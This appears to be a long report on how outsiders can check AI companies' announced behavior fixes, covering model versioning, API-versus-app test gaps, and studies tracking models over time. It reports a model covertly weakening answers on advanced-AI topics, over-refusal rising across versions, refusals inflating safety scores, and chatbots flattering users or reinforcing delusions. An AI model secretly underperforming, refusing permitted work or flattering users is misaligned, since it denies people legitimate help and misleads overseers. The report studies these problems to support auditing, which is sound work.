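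Nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun tests on the first GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, once it leaves the API. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, reproduces a schedule that gives the removal date as 11 December 2026. The developer who started the thread asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot was removed and, if so, which model it would point to. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*, a developer complained that OpenAI had listed the alias gpt-4-turbo for shutdown but not the snapshot behind it.

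### What a model name can prove

A tester can learn little about which version is running from an alias. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. Two researchers could report contradictory results for deepseek-chat and both be right. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so a reader can work out the version from the date of a test, if the researcher gave one.

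A snapshot name is better, but the name in an API response is only text added by the provider's server. The recipient can't use the response to check which weights, system prompt and filters were in place. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* never to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It also says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each next word from the model's predictions) can change under the same name, occasionally with minor effects on behavior. If Anthropic corrected a behavior by adjusting a classifier, the name would stay the same.

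In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users would not have known that their answers had been weakened. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest from researchers, the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. The public record was accurate, but users couldn't use it to check whether a particular answer had been weakened.

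Anthropic handled other sensitive requests to Fable 5 openly, by passing them to a less powerful model. This still complicated outside testing. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one score with them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In a third test, of long tasks, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the response. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes a marker that the API inserts where the models change. If a conversation has already switched, however, later requests can go straight to the substitute without a marker. The testing software Inspect records which model served each answer, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains, so a tester who uses it can separate the two models' results. (UK AISI is the British government's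 AI Security Institute.)

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, offers a stronger link between a test and a deployed model. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short string computed from the version's files. Changing the files changes the hash, so Replicate can't quietly put a new model behind an old identifier, as it could with an alias. Old versions remain available through the API, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version it lists, and the hash doesn't cover anything outside the packaged files. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample. Their host scores don't reflect this difference, since Replicate received three points out of four, the same as five other hosts.

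Hosts can also change a model without changing its name. Many store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save memory, which can alter the model's answers. Together AI was the only host that disclosed the precision for each model. It ran OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4 format, while Groq ran the same weights at a precision it didn't disclose. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. An auditor who tests a fix through a host is therefore also testing the host's choices of precision and filters.

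### Whether the terms of service allow testing

An auditor who finds the right version may still need permission to test it. Abraham and Bucknall concluded that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have terms that could be read that way. Cohere clearly restricts it, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict using their services to compete with them.

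The count of six is best read as an upper limit. A newspaper or university that measures flattery isn't building a rival chatbot, and the outside tests of ChatGPT and Grok went ahead despite these clauses. Abraham and Bucknall's main example of enforcement is Anthropic revoking OpenAI's access in July 2025, which they say press reports linked partly to benchmarking. Because OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat an independent auditor. Vague terms can still deter a small group that can't afford a lawyer or can't risk losing its account. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, along with rules on which changes companies must disclose.

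### The records in late 2026

OpenAI's release notes still describe most behavior changes without a version name or a measurement. On 29 October 2026, the company announced another fix for flattery, in GPT-6. According to the copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update makes answers more concise and reduces "overly flattering language." It applies to Free and Go users and to people who aren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only in the model they are switched to after reaching their message limit.

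OpenAI was unusually clear about who would get the fix, but not about which model it had changed. Three weeks earlier, it had written that Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna while Plus and Pro users get GPT-6 Sol. Readers can infer from the two notes that the fix probably went into Luna. But even a single model name can cover two versions at once. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations but left it unchanged in Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming.

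Release notes can appear weeks after the change they describe. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at certain settings, but the release notes first mention this in an entry dated 4 February. Anyone who tested the model between those dates had no public explanation for a change in its answers.

OpenAI's terminology can also mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that developers could get the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant by requesting gpt-5.2-chat-latest, a name with no date. In May, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the same name under the heading "model snapshots," a term that, read literally, suggests a fixed version.

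Anthropic gives developers firmer promises about what a model name refers to. In 2025 it moved its aliases to a new snapshot, usually within a week of release, but from the Claude 4.6 generation onward, each model name refers to one snapshot. Its records for the consumer app are less complete. The company publishes system prompts, and Willison has compared successive versions to see which instructions Anthropic added or removed. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version for current models, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

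In September 2026, Willison noticed that Claude was following rules for ending conversations that weren't in the published prompt. Claude said the rules came from a separate block of instructions, one of several that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. The unpublished parts could affect safety. Anthropic reported that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt.

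Model retirement limits how long an outsider can check a fix to Claude. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail after retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after giving notice. It acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons. It preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make the models public again, but has set no date. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, which can give an auditor more time. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it, though test results there might differ from those through Anthropic's own API.

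Google and xAI both publish safety results that outsiders can't tie to a particular snapshot, according to evidence Abraham and Bucknall gathered in the first half of 2026. Google compared the refusal rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the kind of comparison needed to verify a fix, but it identified the models only by their family names. It also documents that its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model. xAI published tests of malicious requests in several languages for Grok 4.1 and openly corrected an error in its earlier reporting, but it too identified the model only by its family name.

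### A release note that would make a fix checkable

OpenAI's October 2026 note on flattery is a useful example because it is recent and fairly specific about who gets the change. The table compares the note with the information an outsider would need to check the fix.

| Needed to check the fix | In OpenAI's note of 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact names of the old and new versions, both available through the API | Only "GPT-6" |
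| The part that changed: weights, system prompt, filter or router | Missing |
| Plans, apps and regions covered, with start and completion dates | Plans only |
| How often the behavior occurred before and after, on the same prompts, with the number of prompts and a margin of error | Missing |
| Grading rules and sample prompts | Missing |
| Results for behavior the fix might have made worse | Missing |
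| How long the old version will remain available | Missing |

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A full list of test prompts would let anyone train a model to pass them, and the exact rules of a safety filter would help people get around it. Neither reason applies to the version name, the date or the kind of component that changed. A company could also publish its grading rules with a sample of the prompts and keep the rest private.

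Most of these items already appear in the companies' records. OpenAI gave dated labels and before-and-after scores for its October 2025 fix, and it offers dated snapshots of some models in the API. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models, so it could let an auditor run an old version after customers lose access. If a fix is made outside the weights, the company would also need to log each later change to the system prompt or filters, because the model's name wouldn't show it.

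With such a note, outsiders would still have to trust the company about which version it serves. But they would have two named versions and a stated difference between them, so they could run both on their own prompts and see whether the difference appears.

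## Do tests through the API show what app users get?

Most outside research on chatbots uses the API, while most people use an app or website. Researchers who sent the same prompts both ways have often got different answers. Some of the differences were as large as those between successive versions of a model, which is enough to mislead someone checking a fix.

### Why auditors use the API, and what the app adds

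Through the API, a researcher can use a program to send thousands of prompts overnight, each without any earlier conversation. The researcher can also fix settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In an app, someone has to type each prompt or write software that imitates typing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs.

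An API request bypasses the app's hidden system prompt, its router, and some of its filters, and it lacks the app's memory and web search unless a developer adds them. Some app settings also depend on who the user is, as with ChatGPT's teen mode. Location can matter too. *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se* found that moderation of political content varied more by place than moderation of other topics. Companies also run experiments on some accounts. Since they don't disclose which snapshot runs their chatbots, a researcher can't confirm that the app and the API use the same weights.

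### The same questions on both surfaces

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems between March and May 2026: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. The researchers used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy. Each system got about 1,460 questions, five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface. The researchers' software sent each prompt to both within seconds, so an update between the two tests is unlikely to explain any difference. They turned off memory and custom instructions, and they disabled search or, with Gemini, asked the model not to use it.

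API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). Gaps on some individual tests were far larger. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test where the model fills a blank with one of two options, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test.

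The app was also less consistent. When the researchers repeated a question on the same surface, the result (right or wrong) matched 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app.

These gaps are large compared with the changes an auditor might want to detect. Through the API, the scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, about the same as the gap between the API and the app for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone who tested a model through the API before a fix and in the app afterward could easily mistake the effect of switching to the app for an effect of the fix.

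The gap between API and app scores varies from model to model, so an auditor who tests a fix on only one surface can't assume the gap will cancel out when subtracting the before score from the after score. Wang and colleagues ranked seven systems by API score and by app score, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.07 on school mathematics, where every system scored above 93% and tiny differences decided the order. It was 0.96 on the specialist-knowledge test, where scores were far apart.

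The sycophancy test is the most relevant to announced fixes. It uses quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model judges each quarrel twice, once as told by each person, and counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they were right. Klem and Peters ran the same kind of test and included the Chinese model DeepSeek. They used 1,000 quarrels, compared with 100 in the other study.

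| Share of quarrels in which the model sided with both people | Wang and colleagues: API | Wang and colleagues: app | Klem and Peters: API | Klem and Peters: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 29% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 24% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 56% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 34% | 22% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 32% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14% | 33% | 11% | 21% |
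| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 13% | 21% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | – | 82% | 43% |

For most systems, answers in the app were more sycophantic than answers through the API. The apparent size of an improvement also depends on which of the two is tested. Through the API, GPT-5.4 Thinking was less than half as sycophantic as GPT-5.3 Instant, but in the app it was about a sixth less sycophantic. These are different kinds of model, not one model before and after a fix, but an auditor comparing two versions could be misled in the same way.

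The two studies' results agree for Claude and Gemini but conflict for ChatGPT. Both tested GPT-5.3 in May 2026 using the same API alias. Klem and Peters found sycophancy more than twice as common in the app as through the API, and the result held in each of three repetitions. Wang and colleagues found it slightly less common in the app, but they used ChatGPT Enterprise, a company plan whose settings may differ from those of consumer accounts. The prompts may also have differed, since Klem and Peters required a one-word verdict. Whatever caused the conflict, an auditor can't estimate what app users get by applying a standard adjustment to API results.

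The results also call for caution because the benchmark questions are short and mostly have fixed answers, unlike the conversations in which people get hurt. Some of the gap may also come from different weights. Claude Sonnet scored 93% on the bias test in the main app runs but about 84% when they repeated the test on three accounts as a check. They don't explain this difference, which is much larger than the average gap between surfaces.

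### Can an auditor imitate the app through the API?

If the hidden instructions caused the gap, an auditor could add them to each API request instead of testing the app. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using publicly circulated system prompts that might be incomplete or out of date. Across 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 to 6.4 points, a change well within chance. However, the prompts did make the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's.

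Changing the available settings didn't help much either. The researchers varied temperature and a related setting for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the eight combinations. Varying how long the models reasoned changed it significantly in one of eight.

The average barely changed, but some of the effects on sycophancy were large. Through the API, Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode sided with both people in 14% of quarrels without its published prompt and 44% with it, compared with 33% in the app. Adding the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 21% to 12%, further from the 32% in its app. Only one of the five, GPT-5.4 Thinking, came close to its app's rate, at 27% compared with 24%. Adding a leaked prompt may therefore make an auditor's test less realistic.

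Auditing takes more work because API tests can't replace tests of the app. The results are also harder to interpret, because an auditor who sees the app's behavior change can't restore the old instructions or filter to find out which part of the system the company changed.

### Long conversations about delusions

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the API with the ChatGPT website on the kind of conversation that OpenAI's October 2025 update was meant to improve. They wrote up results from 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic ideas and similar subjects. They tried each opening on GPT-4o and GPT-5's instant model, both through the API and on the website. Kimi K2, an openly available model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. For the website conversations, research assistants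 copied every message across by hand.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply. They marked every instance of four negative behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as referring the user to help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the human graders' average total per reply.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
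|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app, though the difference in negative behaviors was within the margin of error. API tests therefore overstated the improvement between the two models. Negative behavior fell to less than a third of its former level in the app and to less than a sixth through the API. Both improvements were real, but the app figure is the one that matters to ChatGPT users. Even in the app, GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply.

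Conversation length also mattered. GPT-4o initially reinforced delusions less in the app than through the API, but the difference disappeared after about 15 turns. An auditor who stopped after five turns would have overestimated the app's safety.

With only 14 conversations for each model and surface, one unusual exchange can move an average a lot. The human graders also agreed only modestly, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 over all behaviors, 0.68 for referrals to help, 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. The main comparisons came out the same whichever grader the researchers used, so the overall drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is more trustworthy than the figures for single behaviors.

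### Did the October 2025 fix reach the API?

Kirgis and colleagues also found what may be the best outside evidence that OpenAI shipped its update for users in distress. They compared their API conversations from early October with results from mid-August on the same 14 openings. The August results came from SpiralBench, the automated test they had based their own on. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

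OpenAI began releasing its retrained GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which fits the timing of the change. The change was also in the direction OpenAI intended and in the kind of conversation the retraining targeted. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months, so a change in the simulated user or the grading is unlikely to explain GPT-5's reversal. The researchers accessed GPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, which, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to the snapshot then used in ChatGPT. If that was accurate, the app's model had changed too.

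The link to the 3 October update is an inference. The researchers say only that they ran the tests in early October, which could include days before the release. Their appendix on events of 2025 covers GPT-5's launch and Altman's statement of 14 October but not the update. Roughly seven weeks separate the two tests, and OpenAI may have changed the model more than once in between. OpenAI's baseline for the fix was a version dated 15 August, so SpiralBench may have tested an earlier one.

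The size of the reversal is uncertain as well, because only GPT-5 graded both months. The human graders scored only the October conversations, and they put positive behavior ahead by about 2.6 to 1, not ten to one. The October requests also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many companies' models, and an intermediary can affect results.

The model behind the alias had therefore very likely become much safer in these conversations by early October, and the announced retraining was fairly likely the reason. The evidence about the app is indirect, because nobody had run the same conversations there in August. The API test also can't show whether OpenAI's router, the other part of the fix, was working, because the researchers found no sign that it was active in the API. Running the conversation openings in both the API and the app on 2 October, and again once OpenAI had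 finished the rollout, would have given a much clearer answer.

### Filters, and changes made only on the website

A company can change what app users see without changing the API. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8, so anyone testing only through the API would have missed the change. xAI documented no new version.

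The researchers call this a silent patch and mention a post about new system prompts that Musk had shared on 7 November. But xAI may instead have switched the model behind the website, because a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored exactly 70 in their API tests later that month. The web tests were small and done by hand, but the change from erratic scores to a narrow band is hard to attribute to chance.

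The evidence of a general difference is weaker for safety filters. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 prompts on subjects such as religion, hate speech and crime to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025. They counted warnings and evasive answers as moderation, along with refusals, and concluded that the websites consistently moderate more than the APIs. The apparent size of the difference depends heavily on who judged it.

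| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The human raters saw no difference in moderation between website and API for at least 90 of the 100 prompts on either chatbot. A program trained to recognize moderated text, which rated each answer separately, classed 86% of ChatGPT's website answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, the API figure was higher, at 89% compared with 78% on the website. Lipphardt and colleagues average the two chatbots to get 82% for websites and 58% for APIs, which hides that the gaps run in opposite directions.

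Two details of the method weaken the comparison. The researchers sent an introductory instruction as a system prompt through the API but as part of the user's message on the website, and models may respond differently to the two. "GPT-5" may also have been a different model on the website, since ChatGPT could choose between a fast model and a slower one. The study suggests that some sensitive prompts get more guarded answers on the website, but it can't show how much stricter a company's app filter is. It also gives a reason not to rely on one AI judge to measure a filter fix.

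The API can be more cautious than the app in other respects too. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires in the app and through the API. It found lower hostility scores through the API, although one might expect the app to have stronger safety restrictions.

### The difficulty of testing an app

Companies design their apps for people typing one message at a time and try to keep automated traffic out. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to control the websites with Selenium, a common browser automation tool, but couldn't submit their prompts and entered them by hand instead. Scarso and colleagues also worked by hand. Manual entry is practical for a few hundred prompts but not for the thousands an auditor may need to detect a small change.

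Wang and colleagues got automation to work, with considerable effort. They wrote separate software for different providers and logged in to each account manually. They also limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours, so one pass through their questions takes about 29 hours. Small features of the apps could also spoil the test. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software had to enter text without pasting it. They have published their code, as have Klem and Peters, but a website redesign can break such tools at any time.

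An app can also change in the middle of a test. On 5 May 2026, between two rounds of data collection by Klem and Peters, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. They noticed the change and set their software to select the old model by name. Otherwise, their ChatGPT results would have mixed two models under one label.

A company's terms of service may also forbid automated use of its website, even for research, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so an auditor who automates an app may lose the account or face a legal threat. The API is designed for automated use and carries less of this risk. Auditors therefore have both practical and legal reasons to test through the API, even though API tests reveal less about what ordinary users get.

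### Which fixes need a test in the app?

The choice of surface should follow from the part of the system that the company says it changed.

| What the company changed | What an API test can show | What only an app test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the new version behaves better, if the API offers both versions | Whether the improvement survives the app's instructions and filters |
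| The app's system prompt | Little, even with a published copy | Whether the behavior changed |
| Router | How each model behaves when it answers | Whether sensitive messages get the intended treatment |
| Filters outside the model | The effect of any filters that also cover the API | What app users can still get |
| Memory or search | How the model behaves without the app's version of them | Whether saved details or web results bring the behavior back |
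| Age or region settings | Almost nothing | Whether the right accounts get the protection |
| Alerts and other interface features | Nothing | Whether they work |

By this standard, an outsider could have used the API to test OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant while the old and new versions were both available there, but not the router that accompanied it. Testing the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens required real linked accounts. OpenAI first corrected GPT-4o's flattery by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, so outsiders could test that fix only in ChatGPT.

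If the company doesn't say which part it changed, testing in the app is safer, because an unchanged result in the API could mean either that the fix failed or that the company changed something only the app uses. An auditor with a small budget can still run most of a test of new weights through the API, then repeat a random selection of the prompts in the app during the same days. If the amount of improvement differs between the two, the auditor has to base any claim about the app on the smaller sample collected there.

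## What have studies that track models over time found?

Researchers who repeat a test on successive versions of a model usually find that the scores change, and newer versions often do worse. An improvement that outsiders confirm in one release may therefore be gone by the next. But a score can also change for reasons unrelated to the behavior the tester wants to measure, and a dispute from 2023 is still the clearest example.

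### The prime-number dispute

In mid-2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, through the API. In one task, the models had to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labeled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June.

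All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. Even when a model listed the divisors it needed to check, it usually didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the update had changed GPT-4's habitual guess and that it had been bad at identifying primes all along.

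Chen and colleagues' revised paper tests the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced set. The March version did much better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, so more than half would be even and easy to recognize as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The same two snapshots show a near-total collapse, a fall to chance, or no loss of ability, depending on which numbers are in the test.

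GPT-4's answers had also shrunk, from an average of 638 characters to 4. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and answered only yes or no. Without that instruction, the earlier version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the accuracy gap came from how they responded to it. Formatting also affected the programming test. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's output would run exactly as written, and the June version had begun adding text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The added text would still have broken software that ran GPT-4's output automatically.

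Someone checking a behavioral fix can make the same mistakes. A model that refuses everything scores well on a test made up only of dangerous requests, just as a model that always said yes scored well on the all-prime test. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March, but it also became less willing to answer opinion surveys, so part of the apparent safety improvement may have been general reluctance. Shorter answers also leave less room to mention a hotline, which may partly explain why referrals fell after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. An auditor can guard against both problems by including harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones and by recording the length and format of answers along with the score.

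### ChatLog and repeated testing on a schedule

Two measurements can't show when a model changed or whether it changed suddenly. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, sent the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo, an alias for OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3.5, three times a day from 5 March 2023. They had 207 days of answers when they wrote up the results. They also ran 38,730 questions from 20 standard tests once a month.

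Tu and colleagues' daily score measured how closely the words of each answer matched a human-written one. It averaged 0.28 until 23 March, 0.30 from 24 March to 27 June, and 0.25 from 28 June until early October. Within each of the two longer periods, the first and second halves had almost identical averages. The model had therefore changed in two steps, which the researchers could date to the day. The June step fits OpenAI's practice of moving the alias about two weeks after it released a new version.

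The daily score couldn't show whether the answers had improved, partly because shorter answers can match a reference text more closely. The monthly tests were more informative about quality. A reading-comprehension score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April and 44% in September, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78% in June to 73% in July. Most other scores changed much less. An auditor could likewise use a small daily test to date a change and a larger one to judge it.

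Researchers tracked commercial machine-learning APIs before chatbots became popular. Chen and colleagues cite a large collection of answers from these services over time and a method for estimating shifts efficiently. The services did simple classification, such as deciding whether a review was positive, so their answers were easy to check. A human or another model has to grade a chatbot's reply to someone in distress, and a change in the grading can look like a change in the chatbot.

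### Do safety improvements last?

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four openly available model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They took 200 questions from each of five tests covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals, and asked each one in three formats. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues estimated that chance alone would have moved them by 2.2 points. Nineteen of the 40 changes were for the worse.

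The published scores also allow a rough check of whether gains last. Ten scores rose between the first and second generations. Five of them rose again in the third and five fell, although two of those falls were only about a point. The bias test shows both patterns:

| Score on the bias test | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
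| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

An auditor who checked only the first two generations of Qwen would have reported a 24-point improvement, nearly all of which disappeared in the next release. But these were small models, and each generation was a new model with different training, so the figures don't predict how often a company's targeted fix will be undone. Fan and colleagues also adapted four of the five tests from their standard forms. They make the modest, well-supported recommendation that testers treat a score as applying only to the version tested and measure again after each substantial release.

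More reassuringly, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals vary less within a family of models than between families, and concluded that a single snapshot represents its family reasonably well. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, two of Meta's open models, the share of requests refused unnecessarily rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' results. The two-point rise is small compared with the differences between companies, but it means nearly a third more unnecessary refusals, and an auditor checking a fix may need to detect changes of that size.

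The evidence on commercial models is harder to interpret. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models that accept images as well as text. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, while the newer Qwen model refused slightly more. The study's harm scale puts refusals in its lowest category, so Claude got low harm scores partly by refusing. Fewer refusals could mean that a model has become less safe or that it has learned to answer safely. To tell which, a tester has to report the refusal rate separately from the harmfulness of the remaining answers.

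A model can also score so badly at the start that a test has little room to show further decline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down advice to seek outside help, and counts how many times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending help. Older versions in both Claude lines already stopped almost immediately. The newer versions did worse by a very small but statistically detectable amount.

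*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. This design can show that a newer edition gives different moral judgments, but not whether it is better or worse, unless the company has said which judgments it was aiming for.

Kaplan's main criticism of this research is that no study states the smallest change it could have detected. Without that figure, a finding of "no change" means little. The criticism also applies to ChatLog and to Kirgis and colleagues' finding that GPT-5's behavior had reversed between August and October 2025. Chen and colleagues came closest to providing the figure, by reporting how often the same version gave a different answer when they asked again (2.8% and 7.0%).

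None of these studies follows an announced fix through several later updates. The closest example comes from OpenAI's own record, where the model that followed the October 2025 update for users in distress scored lower on the behaviors the update had targeted.

### Changes nobody intended

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

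The longest-running fault Anthropic listed affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August, according to the status notice quoted by Willison (2025). A second fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The complaints at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

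A small outside test could easily have missed them too. If a fault spoils 1% of requests at random, someone who sends 100 prompts has more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing it. Across millions of users the fault will appear constantly, but each user sees only a few bad answers and can't tell a fault from bad luck.

The repair also reached customers at different times. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident log, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September. According to a timeline on FAUN.dev, a website for developers, the routing repair was completed on 16 September on Google's cloud service and on 18 September on Amazon's. A customer who tested Claude through Amazon on the 17th could still have encountered a fault that Anthropic had declared fixed.

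In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, caused another round of complaints. According to The Decoder, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce delays, after internal tests suggested that the results would be only slightly worse. It reversed this on 7 April. A change on 26 March introduced a fault in how the tool stored earlier work, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added a system-prompt instruction to write less, which made the code worse, and removed it four days later.

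Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first reproduce the problems through its own use or its tests. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) attributes the difficulty to staff using different builds of the tool than the public did, the storage fault appearing only in stale sessions, and the tests being too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. The API was unaffected, so an outsider who monitored only the API would have found nothing wrong.

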